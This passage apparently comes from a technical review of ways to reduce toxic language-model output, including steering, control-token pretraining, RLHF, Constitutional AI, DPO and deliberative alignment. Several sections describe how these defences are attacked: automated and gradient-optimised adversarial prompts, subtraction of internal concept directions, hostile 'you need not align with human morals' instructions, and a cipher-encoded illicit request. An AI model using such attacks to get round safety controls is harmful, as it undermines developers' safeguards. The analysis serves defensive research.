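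|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Non-toxic training | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

PPLM, which had looked best in 2020, had almost no effect when Liu and colleagues tested it. They used 25 attempts per prompt instead of 10, sampled from a wider range of tokens, retrained PPLM's classifier and used a larger GPT-2. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, but a method's toxicity probability clearly depends partly on how the method is set up and tested.

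DExperts roughly matched GeDi with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor. It can also steer a model available only through an online service, provided the service returns the model's token probabilities. Liu and colleagues did this with a small version of GPT-3 and cut its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

In the human evaluation, crowdworkers judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. This is consistent with the table, because the workers compared randomly chosen continuations, most of which were probably harmless for both systems, while the toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

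### Rewards and looking ahead

Later methods also adjusted token probabilities but guided the adjustment differently. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a small model to score the text with each candidate token added, giving a reward ρ between 0 and 1. The method keeps only the 20 or 50 most likely tokens and multiplies each one's probability by e^(βρ). With β set to 30, the multiplier for a token with a reward of 0.9 is e⁶, or about 400, times the multiplier for a token with a reward of 0.7.

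The guide reuses its computations for earlier tokens, and it can stay small when the main model grows. Deng and Raffel estimated that writing with the guide takes 3.4 times as much computation for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, but only 3% more for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. But the guide worked less well on the larger model. With β at 100, the toxicity probability fell from 0.257 to 0.005 for GPT-2 and from 0.215 to 0.081 for LLaMA. Deng and Raffel suspect that the guide scored some candidates wrongly because LLaMA divides text into different tokens than the guide does.

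They also report more fluent text than earlier steering methods, but that comparison is doubtful. Their table uses Liu and colleagues' perplexities for the earlier methods but gives plain GPT-2 a perplexity of 11.3, where Liu and colleagues had 25.5.

A guide that checks only the text so far can detect a problem too late. No word in "she's full of" is offensive, for example, but the most likely ending is. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks ahead. For each likely next token, the program uses a smaller model to draft a rough continuation and a classifier to score it. It then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how similar continuations would score, without writing them all out, and favours tokens that probably lead to acceptable text.

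Ahmed and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, using 400 prompts, half of them toxic, and 10 continuations per prompt. Without steering, 37.25% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Writing several continuations and keeping the one the classifier preferred reduced this to 2.75%, and looking ahead reduced it to 0.25%. However, the same classifier steered the model and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the text harmless. Steering towards toxicity instead raised the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation to 93.75%.

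### The limits of a single judge

A guide and a separate judge can still make the same mistakes. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API both to choose the non-toxic training documents and to score the results. Krause, Liu, Deng and their colleagues trained their guides on comment collections from competitions run by Jigsaw, the unit behind Perspective API. If the guide and the judge both fail to flag insults without slurs, or both wrongly flag minority speech as abuse, steering can improve the score without making the text less abusive.

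Gehman and colleagues compared the classifier's judgments with their own on 100 web documents and 100 of GPT-2's continuations. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the continuations, so the classifier was less reliable on the kind of text it had to judge in the test.

The classifier also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original prompts in February 2023. The number classified as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. When they rescored stored outputs from HELM, a public comparison of 37 language models, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd in the ranking by share of toxic outputs.

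Many researchers had compared new scores for their own methods with older methods' scores copied from earlier papers. This could make a new method look better than it was, because the newer classifier was more lenient. Deng and Raffel avoided the problem in 2023 by rescoring the older methods' outputs. Scores fell from 0.520 to 0.257 for plain GPT-2, from 0.360 to 0.093 for non-toxic training, from 0.217 to 0.055 for GeDi and from 0.128 to 0.021 for DExperts. The order stayed the same, which suggests that large differences measured under the same conditions can persist when the classifier changes, though small ones may not.

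The test covers only rude or hostile continuations of sentence fragments, at most 20 tokens long, so it doesn't measure dangerous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and rescore all the outputs whenever they compare methods. After Perspective API closes, researchers will be able to compare new methods only with older ones whose outputs someone has kept.

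## Do control tokens work better when they are present from the start?

Control tokens did little in the 2020 comparison, where researchers added them to GPT-2 only after pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put similar tokens into the training text from the first step. Filtering throws bad text away, but they wanted a model to learn grammar and facts from it without learning to imitate it.

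The models were small, with 124 million parameters each, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Some were trained to avoid toxic language, some to avoid personal data such as names and phone numbers, and some to write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line of code x a reward R(x), which was higher for better text. For toxicity, the scorer was a classifier called Detoxify, and the reward was minus its estimate of the probability that the sentence was toxic, so a harmless sentence had a reward near 0 and a severe insult had a reward near −1.

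### Five ways to use the same scores

Ordinary pretraining raises log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each document x. Korbak and colleagues compared it with five alternatives:

- Filtering used only documents whose average reward was above a threshold.
- Conditional training put a "good" token before each sentence whose reward reached a threshold, and a "bad" token before every other sentence.
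- Unlikelihood training raised the probability of sentences above the threshold and lowered the probability of every token in the rest.
- Reward-weighted regression used every sentence but gave it a weight of exp(R/β), where β is a constant that the researchers choose.
- Advantage-weighted regression was similar, but the weight depended on how far the reward exceeded the model's own estimate of it.

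For a document made of n sentences x¹ to xⁿ, filtering maximises

L_filter(x) = log p(x) if the average of R(x¹), …, R(xⁿ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

where t is the threshold. A document that scores 0 has no effect on the model. Conditional training maximises

L_cond(x) = log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

where cⁱ is the token in front of sentence i. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, as CTRL's developers had done. If a newspaper quotes "People from that town are vermin", a sentence label can mark the quotation as bad and leave the rest of the article alone.

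The second formula includes the control tokens, so the model also learns to predict them. It could then write a "bad" token in the middle of a reply and continue with an insult. To prevent this, the researchers started each text with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero.

They also set a very high threshold for the "good" token, giving it to only about the safest 5% of sentences, according to their forum post about the work, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. For filtering, they kept the best quarter of the documents and went through it four times, so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the others.

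### Toxicity and ability

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one with control tokens, which is more than 90% lower. The scores of the worst texts fell by a similar factor. However, Detoxify both assigned the control tokens and scored the texts, so the model may partly have learned to write what this classifier fails to detect. Such a strict threshold could also have side effects, since a classifier may not score harmless sentences about minorities among the safest 5%.

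Filtering was usually the second-best method, and it beat conditional training on code style. The two weighted methods had little effect. For toxicity, β in the reward-weighted version was 1, so a harmless sentence had a weight of exp(0) = 1 and a severe insult still had a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. The model therefore kept learning from severe insults, which probably explains the poor result.

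To check whether the methods made the models less capable, the researchers fine-tuned the models on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better.

| Training method | Models trained to avoid toxicity | Models trained to avoid personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
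| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The differences between conditional and ordinary training are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on a test in which models write short programs. On the programming test, filtering came closest to the ordinary model and was the only method to close the gap when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

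The researchers also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, on texts x that GPT-3 had written:

distance = average over x of log [ p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x) ]

A smaller distance suggests a more capable model, although the measure favours models trained the same way as GPT-3. Conditional training gave the best balance between this distance and toxicity. Of all the methods, filtering had the largest loss on personal data and code. Leaving the tokens off a random 1% of sentences made the conditional models slightly better, probably because GPT-3's texts contain no such tokens.

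### Adding the tokens late

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the tokens had to be present from the start. They took copies of the ordinary model at 50% and 90% of the way through its training and introduced the tokens for the remainder. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order.

Using control tokens from the start gave lower scores on all three tasks than adding them later. For personal data, the final score was 0.0013 with tokens throughout training, 0.0018 with tokens in the last half and 0.0023 with tokens in the last tenth. The gap was also clear for toxicity. Even a tenth of training is generous for a late method, since developers often spend less than 2% of training on fine-tuning.

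The forum post's suggested explanation, the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", is that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. Korbak and colleagues say they have no strong evidence for it, and their comparison allows other explanations. The models given control tokens late were also trained on less labelled text, so the amount of labelling may matter as much as its timing. Adding new tokens also disrupts a trained model. Performance fell noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of training after the control tokens were introduced, and the model given them for only the last tenth of training had about 300 million tokens to recover and learn.

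The late models also learned from labelled text, as in pretraining, rather than by reinforcement learning. The researchers tried reinforcement learning but left it out because their results with it were not competitive. So the experiment doesn't show that early tokens are better than RLHF. According to the forum post, RLHF should need less feedback to produce a usable assistant, but early tokens could reduce how much RLHF a model needs.

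However, developers may not have to label all their pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues report that Google added control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a far larger model, and had good results on toxicity.

### Searching for prompts that defeat the token

The next test used prompts designed to draw out bad text. The researchers ran ten rounds against each model. In each round, another language model, InstructGPT, wrote 20 prompts, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. As before, the researchers put the "good" token before every prompt and blocked the "bad" one.

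On toxicity and personal data, the model with control tokens scored up to ten times lower than the ordinary model after ten rounds. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the model with control tokens. Introducing the tokens early also helped here. On personal data, a model given the tokens only late in training scored as badly after one round as the model trained with them throughout did after ten.

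But every model's scores kept rising, and none had levelled off by the tenth round. The tokens made an attacker work harder without limiting what the attacker could achieve. The model trained with unlikelihood held up even better against toxic prompts, but that training had badly damaged its ability to predict the last word of a passage.

### When the labels disappear before the end

Gao and colleagues' MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown) reverses the order of Korbak and colleagues' late runs. It puts website names in front of the text for the first 90% of training and omits them for the last 10%. If control depended on having labels until the end of training, the last phase should have weakened it badly.

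This phase did not remove the effect, because the model had already been through it when it wrote far less toxic text after Wikipedia's domain name. Gao and colleagues used Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test, with the same number of texts and the same classifier. Only about 0.26% of the training documents came from Wikipedia, so a model can learn to use a label that appears on about one document in 400.

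The models also differed in what they learned to predict. Gao and colleagues trained theirs to predict the text after each website name but not the name itself, because predicting the names slightly lowered benchmark scores. Their model therefore wasn't trained to produce labels, and they didn't need to block any.

This toxicity test used no prompts. CTRL's Wikipedia code also worked well without a prompt but lost most of its effect after one. Gao and colleagues did not test whether their labels would also weaken after a prompt, or what happens to the labels when a developer later trains the model to answer requests.

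### A channel that the text cannot write to

A prompt can compete with a control token because both reach the model in the same stream of tokens. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) describes Mancelle-3B, a model of about 3 billion parameters that receives its control signal separately. An encoder processes the control signal, and a decoder writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every layer, but nothing in the text can change that output.

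Two tokens would be too small a vocabulary for such a channel, and developers who choose a few categories by hand have to start again if they later need another. The researchers therefore took their categories from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens. Only a few of its many features can be active at once, so each feature tends to have a recognisable subject, such as mortgages or insects.

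They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. They cut about 54 billion tokens of educational web pages into segments of roughly 256 tokens. They ran each segment through Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, and recorded which of 65,536 features responded.
2. They removed features that were too rare or too common, and had a language model discard those without a clear and consistent meaning. This left 16,261. On a sample of 150, their own judgments agreed with the language model's about 80% of the time.
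3. They grouped features with similar descriptions and chose the groups that best covered the training text. The result was 844 conditioning units, made from 7,208 features.
4. For each segment, they gave the encoder up to 48 of the units that responded most strongly to it and up to 48 units that were absent from it. They drew these two numbers at random.

The decoder then learned to predict the segment from the earlier text and these units together. It had a reason to use the channel only if the units told it something that the earlier text did not. If Y is the next segment, C the text so far and F the control signal, the most that the signal can reduce the loss on a segment is

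I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Here H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the text so far leaves four subjects equally likely, the uncertainty about the subject is 2 bits, and a signal that identifies the subject removes all of it. But if the text is halfway through a recipe, the subject is already obvious, so a "cooking" unit removes almost no uncertainty.

To make the signal more useful, the researchers cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined the pieces at random. A recipe might then continue as a football report, a change the model could predict only from the units. In a smaller version of the model, this splicing increased the effect of the control signal at full strength by about 12%.

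The text can affect the channel in one indirect way. When nobody sets the units, the model predicts the next segment's units from what it has written so far. At full steering strength, the developer's settings completely replace these predictions, and the researchers used full strength in the attacks described below.

### Steering under attack

The researchers tested Mancelle-3B on general concepts from AxBench, a public steering benchmark. None of their main tests measured toxicity, dangerous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests. The model had to answer ordinary questions while bringing in an unrelated concept, and a language model scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. When steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is expensive, Mancelle-3B did bring in finance, but its answer was nonsense that classed the beef with "high-risk, high-frequency trading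 assets".

Steering at full strength raised Mancelle-3B's average concept score from 0.27 to 1.31. Two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, scored 1.19 and 1.21 when an instruction in the prompt named the concept. Their scores are within the margin of error of Mancelle-3B's, but they wrote clearly better answers. They were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, over twenty times as many as Mancelle-3B.

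An automated attacker then added text to the user's question to make the model drop the concept. The attacker had access only to the model's replies and could revise its text up to eight times. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score on average, while Qwen kept 26% and SmolLM3 19%.

Those two models had no special training in following such steering instructions. A fairer comparison uses Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on the same 361,000 steered conversations used for Mancelle-3B, but put the concept in the prompt, as a written instruction in one version and as a list of conditioning units in the other. They also tried two stronger attacks. In one, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the added text. In the other, the attacker could access the model's parameters and optimise the numbers that represent the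 added tokens, without being limited to real words.

| Model | Concept score before attack | Kept after automated search | Concepts removed by trained attacker | Kept after optimised input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | 1.31 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia, written instruction | 1.61 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, list of units | 1.13 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

Fine-tuning on steered conversations therefore provided much of the protection against the weakest attack. Pythia with a written instruction started from a higher score than Mancelle-3B, so even after losing 15% it probably still expressed the concept more strongly. Its advantage disappeared under the stronger attacks. When the attacker optimised the input directly, Pythia's score fell to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B's stayed at 1.06.

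Pythia also differed from Mancelle in its pretraining data and design, so the researchers built a closer comparison. They trained a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model with 399 million parameters on the same web pages and conversations. The small Mancelle scored 1.51 for concepts, compared with 0.93 for the best method that kept the ordinary model's text fluent. After the attacks on the input, the small Mancelle still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

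However, the two small models lost about the same proportion of their starting scores. The ordinary model was already hard to steer, so an attacker had little to remove. This control therefore gives good evidence that the new design makes steering stronger, but weaker evidence that it makes steering more robust. It also doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of design, because the ordinary model never had any conditioning units. Separating them would require putting the same units into the ordinary token stream from the start, or adding the separate channel to a model that had already finished pretraining.

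### What the separate channel costs

Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on the academic exam MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. The researchers attribute such losses to their training data, which the model went through nearly ten times. But there may be another cause as well, because the small Mancelle did worse than the ordinary model trained on the same pages. It scored 20.8% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the ordinary model scored 30.0%. It solved 1.2% of programming problems, compared with 10.4% for the ordinary model.

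Part of the MMLU gap may come from the answer format, since early versions of Mancelle-3B often wrote a paragraph when asked for a single letter. The format wouldn't explain the programming result. The two tokens used by Korbak and colleagues lowered performance much less, so the loss probably comes from this particular design rather than from labels in general.

Labelling also takes a lot of computation. Its share of Mancelle-3B's computing budget was only 5 to 10% because the model reused the labelled pages so many times. For a model that reads each page once, the researchers estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Korbak and colleagues' method needs only a small classifier, and developers can reuse its labels for later models.

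### Attacks on the model's internals

The separate channel protects against attacks made through text, but much less against someone who can change the numbers inside the model. Mancelle-3B adds extra information about each input token at 14 of its layers. When an attacker could set these added values freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, or 28% of its starting value. The attack required values well outside the range of any real token, so nobody could do this by typing.

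In another test, the attacker subtracted the internal direction associated with the concept as the model wrote, which anyone who downloads a model's parameters can do. This cut Mancelle-3B's concept score by up to 39% while the text stayed reasonably fluent. The same attack cut the scores of methods that steer an ordinary model after training by between 10% and 65%, so Mancelle-3B was about average.

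These results for general concepts may not extend to harms. A safety control usually has to keep something out of the text. When the researchers tested steering away from general concepts, reversing the control signal worked well, but describing what to avoid in plain language made the model write about it more. The 844 units also come from educational web pages, which may contain too little abusive text to provide good units for abuse. A score that stays at 92% on average may also hide a few complete failures, which matter little for a concept like mortgages but would matter a great deal for instructions to build a weapon.

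### Who controls the token?

The most obvious objection to conditional training is that anyone who can choose the token can ask for the bad text. Korbak and colleagues confirm in the forum post that their models tended to write toxic text when given the "bad" token. They had not systematically tested how the models' abilities differed with the "good" and "bad" tokens.

How dangerous the "bad" token is depends on the threshold. In their experiment, it marked about 95% of sentences, most of them harmless. If the safest 5% contain almost no toxicity, the average for the rest is only slightly above the average for all the text:

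0.0141 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0148

This uses the ordinary model's score as a rough estimate for the training text. By that estimate, a user who chose the "bad" token would get text about as toxic as an ordinary model's, which would mainly undo the protection. If the developer instead marked only the most abusive 1% of sentences, the user would be requesting text like those sentences. A stricter threshold, which marks more sentences as bad, therefore makes the token less dangerous if misused, but the model also learns less precisely what counts as bad.

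A company that runs the model on its own computers can stop users from choosing the control tokens. It can remove these tokens from users' messages, add the "good" token itself and block the "bad" one. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum essay about Korbak and colleagues' work, points out that the company could also record the probability of the "bad" token before setting it to zero. A sudden rise might reveal that a user was trying to get round the restrictions. The company could also use different settings for different customers, for example allowing sexual content in adult fiction but not in a customer service chatbot. Website names are harder to control because they are ordinary text that any user can type.

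None of this helps once the parameters are public. One suggestion in the forum discussion is to delete the "bad" token before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover the numbers that represent it. Another is to block the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity. The discussion reports no test of either. Even with the token deleted, the model would keep whatever it had learned from the text marked with it, and a user could still omit the "good" token or fine-tune the model on new examples. Filtering has an advantage for public models because it leaves most of the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

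Developers still have to choose their categories in advance. To make changes easier, the forum essay suggests testing new tokens through fine-tuning first and saving the successful ones for the next full training run. SafeLM later used just one tag, for harmful text.

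## How does response alignment change what a model says?

A control token affects a model's text only when someone supplies it. Response alignment changes what the model writes by default when a user asks for something. Most current recipes descend from the one for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe its three steps:

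1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. **Comparisons.** For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. From these pairs, a second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred.
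3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 more prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the scores differ by 2, the reward model in effect predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 if they did and 2.13 if they chose the other one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a reward of zero has no meaning by itself.

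The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, which limits what any reward model can learn from their choices. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from.

### The penalty for drifting

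Reinforcement learning on the reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would be to write only the highest-scoring text, over and over. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and maximise

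average of r(x, y) − β × log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ]

The average is over the new model's own replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

The best possible solution has a simple form. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another must bring no gain. For a given prompt, this requires

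r(x, y) − β × log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ] = the same constant for every reply y

Rearranging gives

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same result holds when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

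Suppose that a model has two possible replies with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that their rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, the first keeps a weight of 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.7, and the second gets 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22. Dividing by the total of 2.92 gives new probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76. A weaker penalty changes them more:

| β | First reply (reward 0) | Second reply (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.30 |
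| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Because an exponential is never zero, any reply that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. If a model gives an abusive reply with probability 0.02 before training, and the reward for that reply is 5 points below that of every other reply, training with β = 1 lowers the probability to about 0.00014, or once in 7,300 replies. If a hostile prompt had raised the original probability to 0.5, training would lower it only to 0.0067, or once in 150. A user who finds a prompt that strongly favours abuse can therefore recover some of the abusive replies that training suppressed, even if the reward model scores them correctly.

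Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, reinforcement learning and steering methods such as PPLM are different ways of approximating the same target. To ban a word, a developer can choose a different target that gives zero probability to every text containing the word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. The simplest way to reach this target is to discard each text that contains the word and generate another.

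Real training probably stops well short of the optimum. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results with β at about 0.01 to 0.02. At the optimum for β = 0.02, a one-point difference in reward would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-reward reply by e⁵⁰, which would leave almost no variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

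### InstructGPT and toxic text

Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity on 5,000 prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, chosen to cover the whole toxicity scale evenly. They told the models to be respectful, told them to be biased, or gave them no instruction. The table shows the average Perspective API scores for models with 175 billion parameters. Earlier results for GPT-2 are based on the worst of 25 attempts, so they aren't comparable with these averages.

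| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 without an instruction, less toxic when told to be respectful, and much more toxic when told to be biased. A smaller version, with 6 billion parameters, had a toxicity score of 0.512 when told to be biased. The model trained only on demonstrations had low toxicity scores in all three settings, but human raters found that its continuations fit the prompts least well, possibly because they were very short or broken.

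The training instructions explain much of this. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something harmful. InstructGPT therefore learned to follow requests for bias as it did other instructions.

Later models produced less toxic text by default. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that, given a non-toxic prompt, they had about a 1% probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Changes to Perspective API make comparisons with the 2020 figures unreliable, but plain GPT-2 still scored 26% when Deng and Raffel rescored it in 2023. Hostile instructions, such as telling the model that it need not align with human morals, could still make later models produce toxic text.

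Response alignment by reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, even for the largest InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. This training also made the model worse at some reading comprehension and translation tasks. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning repaired most of this damage, but raising β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, did not, even at 100 times its usual value.

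### Written principles in place of ratings

Collecting tens of thousands of human judgments is slow, and nobody can read them all to find out what behavior they reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced the human judgments about harm with a short list of written principles, but kept those about helpfulness.

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, and has two stages. In the first, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. For example, if asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model might first recommend an app, then note in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally rewrite the answer to advise against it. The researchers repeated this up to four times with different principles, then fine-tuned a pretrained model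 on the revised answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful request. Another model takes both answers and one of 16 principles as input and estimates the probability that each answer is the less harmful one. These probabilities become the labels, so a judgment of 80% counts for less than one of 99%. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in RLHF.

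Among the largest models, which had 52 billion parameters, crowdworkers judged those trained on the principles to be less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human feedback alone. The models trained on the principles also explained their objections, where the earlier models had often answered "I can't answer that". Part of this advantage arose because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Anthropic had collected the older feedback on harm without this instruction, and that feedback had probably taught the comparison model to be evasive.

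Many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and with large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique first worked about as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's decisions easier to inspect.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, simplified the procedure by using the formula for the optimum in reverse. If the new probabilities depend on the rewards, the rewards can also be calculated from the probabilities:

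r(x, y) = β × log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very hard to calculate, because it adds up over every possible reply. But it is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β × log [ p_new(y₁ | x) / p_old(y₁ | x) ] − β × log [ p_new(y₂ | x) / p_old(y₂ | x) ] )

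The earlier example confirms the relation. With β = 1, the probability of the preferred reply rose from 0.3 to 0.76 and that of the other fell from 0.7 to 0.24. The difference between the log ratios is log(0.76/0.3) − log(0.24/0.7) ≈ 0.93 + 1.07 = 2, which is the original difference in reward.

Direct preference optimisation lets a developer train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence on training. In a simpler version without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation did at least as well as PPO, a reinforcement learning method, at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

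The method aims at the same optimum as RLHF, so like RLHF it doesn't erase unwanted replies. Its loss depends only on the difference between two replies, so the loss can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability drops more. That lost probability may go to replies that nobody has compared.

### Rewards as control codes

Rewards can also serve as labels for conditional training. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) generates many texts with a model, scores them and sorts them into groups from worst to best. It puts a token for the group in front of each text and trains the model to predict the text from that token, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. It then uses the best group's token to generate new texts and repeats the process.

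*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses several labels at once. One model first learns from human ratings to score answers for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The language model then trains on answers labelled with these scores, so users can later request a particular combination. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) lists SteerLM among methods for adjusting the balance between competing goals.

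Bayes' rule shows how close this is to RLHF. For a model trained on labels, the probability of a reply after the label "high" is

p(y | x, high) ∝ p_old(y | x) × p(high | x, y)

This equals the RLHF optimum if the chance of receiving the label "high" is proportional to exp(r/β). In the example with two replies, suppose the first receives the label 10% of the time and the second 74%. The weights are then 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.222, which again give probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76.

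As with other control codes, the developer has to control who sets the labels, because they switch the model's behavior. RLHF provides no such switch, although later fine-tuning can undo much of its effect.

### Teaching the model the policy

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, the written rules help to produce the training labels, but the model that answers users doesn't learn the text of the rules. It has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It has four steps:

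1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related requests together with the relevant part of OpenAI's policy, and record its reasoning and answers. A judge model with access to the policy filters the results.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model now has to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the policy.

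In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter cipher to ask how to take payments for a pornographic site without the police finding out. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, compares it with the policy and refuses. A model that only checked requests for familiar wording might have missed this one.

OpenAI reports that none of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched o1 on both resisting jailbreaks and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. But o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy training.

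Other groups soon trained reasoning models on similar data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which training on simple reasoning examples made models about as safe as training on more elaborate ones, so long deliberation may not be the main reason the models became safer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour after such training to the base model, as one would expect if alignment makes unsafe replies rarer without eliminating them.

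### Safe partial answers

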